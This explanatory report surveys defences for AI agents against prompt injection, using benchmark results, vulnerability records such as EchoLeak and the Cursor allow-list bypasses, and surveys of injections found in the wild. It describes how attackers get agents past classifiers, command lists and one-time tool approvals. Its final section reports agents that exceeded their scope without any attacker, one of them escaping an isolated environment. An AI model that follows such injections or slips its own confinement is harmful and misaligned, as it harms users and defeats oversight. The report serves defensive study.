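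Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted the first eight tasks in three of AgentDojo's settings. The success rates are averages over three runs.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did worse overall than the standard one. The researchers suspect that its milder wording, meant to reassure the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the attack lowered the first factor of the product, and the result is weak evidence about whether it raised the second. The same problem is clearer in the office tasks, where the agent ignored the injections even without Progent, so those tasks couldn't test the defence.

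The counts are also small. On Slack, the rates correspond to about 13 successes in 120 trials with the standard attack and 5 with the adapted one. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases at temperature zero, so their agreement is weak evidence about other cases. Progent's developers reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, so the two studies agree. Neither study's search for attacks was nearly as long as that of Nasr and colleagues, and Narisetty and colleagues call their comparison with that work suggestive rather than conclusive.

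*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a fixed check on a larger scale, but for leaked secrets instead of tool calls. An automated attacker revised its messages over hundreds of rounds against nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was application code that examined each response before the user received it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits this task because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear. A refund request has no forbidden string to look for, so the code has to determine whether the customer is entitled to the payment.

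### Four monitors and one judge

Aljumaily and colleagues measured both factors separately. Their agent has 12 tools, five for reading data and seven for taking actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing a setting on an industrial machine. While performing 13 tasks, it reads material containing injected instructions. Software then converts the arguments of every executed call to a standard form and compares them with what the user's request authorises. This check doesn't use any defence's output, so a monitor can't influence its own score.

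The researchers built four monitors of increasing strictness. They first checked how many of 33 harmful calls, many of them boundary-case inputs, each monitor would allow. They then ran the whole agent with two real models, using 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence. In each model's cells, the first figure is the share of episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call, and the second is the share in which the attack succeeded.

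| Monitor | Harmful calls allowed, of 33 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67%, then 66% | 86%, then 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 63%, then 42% | 88%, then 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 67%, then 10% | 81%, then 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 67%, then 9% | 81%, then 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task, and a rule against sending out confidential data | 1 | 64%, then 1.3% | 84%, then 7.7% |

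The larger model obeyed the attacker more often, but more than nine-tenths of its harmful proposals failed under the strictest monitor. The 7.7% is 12 episodes, and in all of them the agent wrote a false statement in a permitted report. If all 13 tasks had the same number of episodes, each had 12, so this attack worked every time with the larger model. It was the only attack that could succeed under this monitor, and how often it did depended on the model. The smaller model wrote the false statement in only 2 episodes.

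Naive checks allow three times as many of the harmful calls as hardened ones, but the two performed about equally with real models because the injected messages were fixed and didn't disguise the arguments. In a simulation, an attacker who varied the arguments over 25 attempts succeeded in 85% of campaigns against the naive checks and 31% against the hardened ones. A shop that tested its refund check only with ordinary injections could conclude that a naive check was good enough.

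With the 7B model, spotlighting combined with a detector stopped all 156 attacks, and the agent still completed every ordinary task. The combination also stopped the false report, which no monitor could. This went against the assumption behind the researchers' main simulation that defences on the model's side weaken under repeated attack. With the smaller model, the same combination let 10% of attacks through, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 50% to 37%. The detector was the same model with instructions to classify text, so its quality depended on the model.

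This is a reason to use a detector alongside a monitor, especially where the agent writes free text. The detector may still fail against an attacker who targets it, since Nasr and colleagues broke all four detectors they attacked this way.

The study has other limits. Both models are small and old. The strictest monitor enforced the same policy that the judge applied, so the 1.3% and 7.7% figures are less informative than the comparison between monitors and the kind of attack that survives. The judge detected false reports only by an exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases. In 13% of the smaller model's attack episodes, unreadable or empty output ended the run, which may have hidden further attacks. The judge's basic labels still seem sound. Two of the researchers labelled 200 episodes by hand, and each agreed with the judge at least 96% of the time on whether the model had proposed the attacker's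 call.

### Simulated models and reviewers

Aljumaily and colleagues had to rely on simulation for the compromised model, their grade A4. They rated the harm of each call, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data, and counted ratings of 8 or more as severe.

| Monitor | Episodes with any breach | Episodes with a severe breach | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
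| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Naive argument checks | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.9 |
| Permissions tied to the task | 23% | 0% | 0.7 |

Against this attacker, the naive argument checks gave no more protection than the list of permitted tools alone. The strictest monitor still allowed a breach in 23% of episodes, or three of the 13 tasks, but only through calls with low ratings. Each rating is based on the tool and not the content of the call, so a false safety report is rated 3 even if somebody acts on it. A company that depends on its reports should rate such a breach higher.

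Human approval is the usual answer to harm of this kind. In the simulation, having a person review only severe calls improved nothing, because the monitor had already refused all of them. Requesting approval for any call that changes something once the agent had read untrusted text reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, with about 0.57 requests per ordinary task. This benefit depends on taint tracking. When the tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69 but went no higher, since the monitor was still in place.

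These results assume a particular kind of reviewer, who catches a harmful call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93<sup>k</sup>

where L is the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task, which stands for fatigue, and k is the number of earlier requests and attempts in the attack. With L = 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful calls at first and 36% after ten requests. With no monitor behind this reviewer, a compromised model that keeps asking always gets a severe action through.

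The approval budget changes that by limiting the number of requests.

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe breach, reviewer but no monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 8 | 98% |
| No limit | 100% |

Real reviewers may be much worse than the simulated one. In Anthropic's study, only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. If reviewers caught attacks at that rate, even a single request would give the attacker an 86% chance of success. A limit on requests would still help, because it can only reduce the number of chances the attacker gets. How much it helps depends on how real reviewers behave, and the study with the simulated reviewer did not observe any.

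Reviewers also can't make up for gaps in a policy. When each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, adding review halved the average harm, from 1.62 to 0.80. When the chance was 40%, review reduced harm by only a third, from 3.21 to 2.17.

### Checks that use a language model

Aljumaily and colleagues could write exact permissions because they knew all 13 tasks in advance. An assistant that takes arbitrary requests needs permissions for tasks that nobody has listed beforehand, and three systems from 2026 use language models to supply those permissions.

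**ToolFence** has a model write the permissions in advance. If an employee asked for a £30 refund on an order, the permission would name the refund tool, the order, the amount and a single use. Fixed code then checks each call, including the source of every sensitive value, against the permissions. It reserves the single use before running the call and keeps it reserved if the payment service doesn't confirm the outcome, so a retry after a lost reply can't cause a second refund.

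Much of the protection comes from the checks on argument values. On a mixed set of attacks through data and memory with Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the complete system and 24.0% succeeded when Li and colleagues removed these checks. The system is weaker on long tasks. On AgentLAB, between 20% and 38% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker can plant a fraudulent option among several records so that choosing it looks like an ordinary next step, and code that compares a call with a permission can't detect the fraud.

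**AgentVisor**, by Ying and colleagues, uses a second language model to check every call. This model receives the system prompt, the user's request, a short summary of earlier steps and the proposed call, but not the raw text of emails or web pages. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user named. If any check fails, the model returns an explanation of the problem and the agent tries again.

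With GPT-4o as the agent, the most effective AgentDojo attack template succeeded 45.1% of the time without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. The other six templates succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases without a defence, so AgentVisor could lower their success rates only slightly. Ying and colleagues also tried an attack that told the judging model to skip its check, and it never succeeded, but they didn't run a search that learns from failed attacks.

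The agent's second attempt runs without another check, which violates Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. These tests don't examine whether an attacker could exploit this gap. The agent is supposed to make the second attempt from the cleaned history, without the outside text, which reduces the danger. But the history includes arguments that the agent wrote after reading the attacker's text, and they may contain some of that text. Checking the second attempt with fixed code would close the gap with little overhead.

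**VIGIL** defends against attackers who supply tools. One model derives limits from the user's request, and another rewrites tool descriptions to remove commands. The agent then drafts several possible sequences of steps, and a verifier approves one. Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on SIREN, their collection of 959 attacks in tool descriptions, results and error messages, where the agent had 496 tools to choose from. The attack success rate fell from 73.8% to 8.1% with Qwen3-max and from 58.9% to 12.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the verifier, the rate with Qwen3-max was 45.1%.

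VIGIL did worst against tools whose descriptions presented them as better versions of a legitimate tool. These attacks succeeded 24% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a description contains no command to remove, and a model that compares it with the user's request may find nothing wrong. A fixed list of four reviewed tools avoids this problem for the shop.

All three systems depend on a language model's decisions for their security, so the monitor argument doesn't fully apply to any of them. It applies best to ToolFence, where fixed code makes most decisions and a model only sets the permissions.

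### What the checks cost in completed tasks

The next table compares the share of tasks that agents completed with and without a defence. The agents were not under attack, except possibly in the first row, where the two accounts of CaMeL's result differ.

| Defence | Tested by | Agent's model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its developers | o3 | 84% | 77% |
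| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66% | 43% |
| CaMeL | Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 80% | 47% |
| CaMeL | Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 31% |
| ToolFence | Its developers | Qwen3-max | 66% | 64% |
| AgentVisor | Its developers | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% |
| VIGIL | Its developers | Qwen3-max | 80% | 74% |
| VIGIL | Its developers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 41% |
| Permissions tied to the task | Aljumaily and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% |

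Developers mostly found that their own system caused only small losses, while CaMeL's large losses all appear in tests by its competitors. Progent fits this pattern, since Narisetty and colleagues, who hadn't built it, saw task completion fall from 45% to 27%, with about 15 times as many model calls per task. They measured completion only under attack. Developers may tune their own system more carefully than a rival's. The choice of model may also explain the difference, since CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program in advance, and Progent's rules in Narisetty and colleagues' test came from a 7B model instead of GPT-4o. To separate these explanations, someone with no stake in any of the systems would have to run them all on the same current model.

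Much of the loss in completed tasks depends on what happens after a refusal. Ying and colleagues tested a version of AgentVisor that blocked bad calls without explaining why. Under indirect injection, the agent completed 13% of its tasks with this version, compared with 67% when it could correct itself. ToolFence's reviewer, which can add missing permissions, serves a similar purpose. A refund agent could get the same benefit from a monitor that returns a short reason, such as "this order belongs to another customer". The designer would have to weigh that benefit against the small amount of information each refusal reveals.

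The checks also take time. In Li and colleagues' measurements, an AgentDojo task took 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. AgentVisor made ordinary tasks take about 1.4 times as long. A monitor that only compares values with a database needs no extra model call, so it avoids most of this delay for a fixed job like refunds.

### What remains, and who must write the policy

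The attacks that got past the best checks in these experiments all used harmful calls that the rules permit. A correctly enforced policy would allow the false report, the fraudulent option in a long task and the attacker's account in the user's own request. Narisetty and colleagues consider one version of this the deepest open problem. A user may ask an agent to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email requests one. Whether the agent should act then depends on a stranger's text, so a rule that keeps untrusted text from influencing decisions would also prevent the task. Existing systems ask the user to confirm, which brings back the problem of reviewers growing tired of checking requests.

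How much remains also depends on how precise the policy is. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised calls and compared policies at four levels of detail.

| What the permission specifies | Unauthorised calls allowed |
|---|---|
| The tool | 89% |
| Also where the values must come from | 81% |
| Also the stage of the task | 41% |
| Also the number of uses | 1.8% |

The size of the improvement at each level reflects the researchers' choice of examples, which included many calls that used a permission at the wrong stage or a second time. But each level stopped calls that the previous ones had allowed, and no level refused a legitimate call. A policy consisting only of "the agent may issue refunds" would put almost no limits on how the agent issues them.

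At the shop, the people responsible for refunds know the deadline, the limit and the exceptions, so no model has to help write the policy. A general assistant has no such list, so a model must write at least some of its permissions, and it matters what that model reads. ToolFence drafts its first policy using only the user's request and tool definitions that the operator controls. Progent can change its rules in response to tool results, which an attacker may have written. A test of such a system should therefore give attacker-written text to the model that writes the policy and count the harmful permissions it grants, whether or not the agent uses them.

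## What vulnerability records and incidents in deployed systems show

A policy can be open to attack even when no language model writes it. In Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI, ordinary code limited which files the agent could change, but the code used the model's output to set part of that limit. The flaw is listed in the public register of the CVE Program, which gives each disclosed vulnerability a number and a short description. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes these entries, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a note on whether it knows of any exploitation.

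Vulnerability and incident records cover products in everyday use, whereas most experiments on agents use simulated offices and bank accounts. The table sorts five of these records by the assumption that failed.

| Premise that failed | Product and record | Control | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted data can't set the policy | Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 | Limit on where the agent may write | Version 0.39.0 |
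| A list of commands matches their effects | MS-Agent, CVE-2026-2256 | List of forbidden commands | No patch when the record appeared in March 2026 |
| A list of commands matches their effects | Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | List of allowed commands | Version 2.3 |
| Every route passes through the check | Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Filters on input and output, approved web addresses | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 |
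| An approved tool stays the same | Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | One-time approval of a tool | Version 1.3 |

### A limit that came from the model

Codex CLI runs on the user's computer. Its designers assumed it would write only inside the workspace, the folder where the user started the session, and a sandbox enforced this limit. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead base the limit on a working folder path that the model generated. If that path was outside the workspace, the sandbox would let Codex CLI write there.

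The shop would make the same mistake if its refund call had a field for the maximum refund. A monitor that checked the amount against that field would apply its rule correctly every time but prevent nothing, because whoever made the call could also set the maximum. The monitor argument's premise that every allowed call is authorised would then be false.

OpenAI's fix sets the boundary based on where the user started the session and converts it to a standard form. The model can no longer influence the boundary, so the fix works however badly the model behaves. The flaw didn't affect a separate ban on network access, because that ban didn't depend on the folder. An attacker could have damaged files, but commands inside the sandbox still couldn't send data out.

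### Lists of commands and what the commands do

Many programming agents can use a shell, a program that runs typed commands. MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building agents, tried to block dangerous commands by comparing each command with a list of forbidden patterns. The CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) explains that a shell accepts many ways of writing the same command, so an attacker can get past the check by using one that the list doesn't include. The attacker's text could come from a document that a user asks the agent to summarise.

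The Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published its note 46 days later, after receiving no patch or statement. The Center advises users to give the agent only trusted content, run it in a sandbox with few permissions, and replace the list of forbidden commands with a strict list of allowed ones.

An allow-list is the better default, but the code editor Cursor shows that it can fail too. By default, Cursor's agent needs approval for every shell command. Users who tire of this can let it run listed commands automatically, on the assumption that anything unlisted will still need approval. Three records describe ways around that list:

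- In versions before 1.3, an attacker could place an unlisted command inside a listed one, according to the CVE Program (2025).
- In versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0, an error in the code that compared commands with the list let unlisted ones run, as described in HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution*, a report from a security company.
- In versions before 2.3, some commands built into the shell ran without appearing on the list and without approval. The CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) adds that they could change settings that listed commands read when they start.

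The last flaw broke both premises of the monitor argument. The built-in commands never went through the check, and the changed settings let a listed command do something its user had never approved. The record lists every version before 2.3 as affected, so this flaw was probably present while Cursor repaired the others. The record has no details of what the repair changed, so it's unclear whether Cursor closed one gap or redesigned the check.

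Rules that identify shell commands by name are unreliable because a command's effect also depends on its arguments, nested commands and settings elsewhere in the system. The *Tether* monitor avoids this problem by observing the operations a command requests from the operating system. More simply, the shop could give its agent no shell. Allowing only four tools restricts the agent much more than allowing only four shell commands, provided that each tool does one thing and checks its inputs.

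### EchoLeak and the route through the chat window

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal data through it by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker with the same powers as a stranger who files a ticket at the shop. The attacker can send text but can't use Copilot. When the employee later asks about internal matters, Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential documents.

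Microsoft had three safeguards, each with its own assumption.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier for injected instructions | An attack will look like an instruction to an AI system | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The filter recognises every link | It missed one way of writing them |
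| A browser rule that loaded images only from approved addresses | An approved address can't pass data on | A Microsoft service on the list would contact other addresses on request |

The data leaked when the chat window displayed Copilot's answer and automatically loaded an image. A monitor that checked only the agent's tool calls would have missed this, because there was no tool call to refuse at that point. Displaying the answer sent a request to the internet, so the designers should have treated display as a capability and checked it. The link filter and the chat window also interpreted the same text differently, which is the weakness that boundary-case inputs exploit.

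Layered defences are weaker against a patient attacker than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 95% of attacks, and their failures are independent. An attack chosen at random then gets through 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 8,000 attempts. But an attacker who can study the safeguards separately needs to find only one way past each, and an attack that combines the three may succeed almost every time. The researchers at Aim built their demonstration this way.

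Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft has reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Where these options apply, the wording of an attacker's email no longer matters, but Copilot may also miss useful information. A better classifier would have made the attack harder to write without ruling it out.

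Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. They believe this kind of hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. It might have stopped that particular email, but spotlighting works in much the same way, and adaptive attackers got past spotlighting in most of the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Reddy and Gujral's proposals for stricter browser rules and access controls based on where data came from have a firmer basis, because they don't depend on the model following instructions.

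The paper calls EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that caused "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Researchers demonstrated the exfiltration, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

OSV's *Unsafe symlink following in restricted workspace-write sandbox leads to RCE* (2025) records an earlier flaw in Codex CLI, from August 2025. The agent followed symbolic links out of its permitted folder, so a malicious project could cause it to overwrite files elsewhere. The boundary was set correctly, but the code didn't check where a path finally led. Ananto and colleagues' method addresses this problem by resolving links before comparing paths.

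### A tool that changed after approval

Cursor can also start MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to an agent. A configuration file in the project names the command that starts each server, and the user approves the configuration once. Check Point Research, part of a security company, identified the assumption behind this design, which is that a configuration's future behaviour remains trustworthy once a user has accepted it.

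Approving an MCP server once can fail to protect users when several people share a project. According to the CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), someone with permission to edit the project could wait until a colleague had approved a harmless server and then replace its command with a malicious one. Cursor didn't warn the colleague or ask for approval again, and the malicious command ran whenever the colleague opened the project.

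In this attack, the editor itself runs the command, so a language model that resists every injection would not help, and neither would a monitor on the model's calls. The attacker needs more access than a stranger with a web form has, such as a colleague's account or control of a file on the victim's computer.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and the record, published on 1 August, lists version 1.3 as the fix. A sound fix must tie approval to the exact content the user saw, so that any change requires a new decision. One way is to store a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes whenever the file does. This works for a local file but not for a tool on someone else's server, because the server's owner can change the code while the local configuration stays the same. The shop could avoid the problem by running its own copy of any outside tool and reviewing each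 update before installing it.

### What the records leave out

A single record can disprove the claim that a control always works. After three bypasses, nobody can reasonably treat Cursor's list of allowed commands as a firm limit on what the agent runs. But a record doesn't show how often a control fails, because nobody counts the sessions in which it worked or the attacks that failed. Cursor has four of the records described here and MS-Agent has one, which may only mean that more people examined Cursor.

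Selective disclosure makes comparison harder. Security companies such as Aim, Check Point and HiddenLayer gain publicity from finding flaws in popular products and have less reason to examine obscure ones. Vendors can also fix hosted services without telling anyone.

In-policy misuse is largely absent for a different reason. A vulnerability record usually requires a fault that the vendor can repair, and a project may reject reports in which no boundary failed, as OpenClaw's rules show. The false report that got past the strictest monitor in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests would therefore probably not get an entry. A shop that studied only these records might repair all its checks and still overlook the harm that is possible when checks work correctly.

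CISA's entry on exploitation can only reflect what the agency knew at the time of its assessment, so it does not rule out later attacks. CISA lists no exploitation for EchoLeak, for the changed tool in Cursor or for Cursor's built-in commands. It made the assessment for the built-in commands 16 minutes after the CVE Program published the record.

Severity scores can depend on who assigns them. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the official EchoLeak record, lists scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST, partly because Microsoft counted effects beyond Copilot and NIST didn't. An automated forecast in the same entry gives a 7% chance of exploitation, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers.

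Microsoft's description of EchoLeak is one sentence long and mentions neither the email nor any of the three safeguards. In May 2026, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for a separate flaw with the same title as the EchoLeak advisory. The title identifies the harm but not the assumption that failed, so readers can't tell from it whether the same mistake has happened again. Designers learned much more from the independent account of EchoLeak than from the official record.

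### Injections and malicious tools in circulation

Vulnerability records describe what an attacker could do. To find out what people are attempting, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for indirect prompt injections. The company published its results in April 2026. The search had three stages:

1. Software looked for phrases that are common in known injections.
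2. Google's model Gemini judged the purpose of the text and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

The last two stages were necessary because most of the initial matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others gave advice to AI systems that summarise the page, promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number aimed to steal data, and several tried to make an agent delete its user's files. Google considered these attempts crude and found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

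The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, while one from 2,500 to 3,300 would almost certainly be real. The archive's monthly size also varies, and the post mentions no adjustment for this.

The method is also best at finding unskilled attackers, because it starts from familiar phrases. The EchoLeak email got past a classifier by avoiding that style, and in Leong's tests GPT-5.5 followed calm requests after refusing urgent ones. The archive excludes most social media and pages that require a login, and it wouldn't contain a private email or a ticket filed with a shop, where a targeted attack is more likely to appear.

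Other reports also suggest growing interest in indirect prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers findings on web-page injections that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

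For a newer survey, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components that developers install, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The analysis ran from July to October 2026 and covered software packages from npm and PyPI, MCP servers, and agent skills, which are packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do. Ox sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such components.

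| Share of flagged components with | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or a poisoned tool description | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs during installation or loading | 16% | 0% |

Among skills, 44% contained instructions to send data out. These percentages apply to components Ox had already flagged as suspicious. The magazine doesn't report how many Ox flagged, so nobody can use the percentages to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen MCP server is malicious. Comparing the rows is more useful. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss a skill whose danger lies entirely in its text.

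Ox also found that 82%, apparently of the flagged MCP servers, were malicious in the first version it observed. If so, asking users to approve every change would have helped with at most 18% of them, because the rest had no earlier harmless version on record. The fix for Cursor's changed tool is still necessary, but somebody also has to review a tool before its first use. That may be difficult, since 67% ran on their publisher's own computers, where customers can't verify the code.

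### Where the records and the experiments agree and clash

The same kinds of control failed in the vulnerability records and in experiments. EchoLeak got past a classifier, and adaptive attackers got past all four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. The problems with Cursor's and MS-Agent's lists resemble a result from Aljumaily and colleagues, whose list of permitted tools let through most of the harmful calls. In experiments, attacks through tool descriptions also got past CaMeL, which is consistent with Ox's finding that some tools carry hostile text.

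The records also show a gap in the published threat models. Most of the flaws described here were in components of the kind that Aljumaily and colleagues include in their trusted base: the code that set the folder limit, the code that compared commands with a list, and the approval that never expired. An experiment that assumes these parts work can't find flaws in them, so a designer who uses its results has to test them separately.

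The evidence on how serious the threat is seems to conflict. Adaptive attacks succeed more than 90% of the time in many experiments, but Google found mostly crude attempts, and CISA listed no exploitation of the flaws it assessed. In SC Media, a writer from the security company Sophos calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers.

Several explanations are possible. Experiments give attackers a known target and plenty of feedback, and most real attackers have neither. Google suggests that attackers weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits, and that hijacked systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. In EchoLeak, the email included an instruction for Copilot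 not to mention the email, and the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because none of them recorded whether an agent obeyed the text it read. The shop therefore shouldn't use today's low number of known attacks to estimate p, the probability that an attempt against its own agent succeeds. That number depends on how many people try, which could change quickly if someone found that the shop's refunds were easy to get.

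There is also little evidence of how the strictest designs perform in practice. The Sophos author writes that no mainstream programming agent has adopted CaMeL or a similar architecture. The absence of publicly reported failures in such systems may reflect how few people use them.

### Agents that exceed their scope without an attacker

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the US think tank CSIS, recounts that in 2026 agents under test also exceeded their authorised scope without any injected instruction, in one case exploiting an unknown vulnerability while escaping an isolated environment.

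A threat model that starts with an outside attacker does not cover cases with no sender to block and no hostile text to detect. The assumption that the model is compromised still covers the agent's calls in those cases.

But designers who make that assumption usually also assume that nobody tampers with the monitor. This is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger who can only write tickets, but less safe if the model itself can find and exploit flaws in the software that confines it. The designer then has to treat the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base, and keep the monitor's code, rules and passwords on a system the agent can't reach.

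Narrow tools help here too, because an agent with only the shop's four tools has few ways to probe the software around it. The shop could also set a daily refund limit at the payment service, under a separate account. That limit would still apply if the agent got past the monitor, just as the ban on network access in Codex CLI still applied when the folder limit failed.
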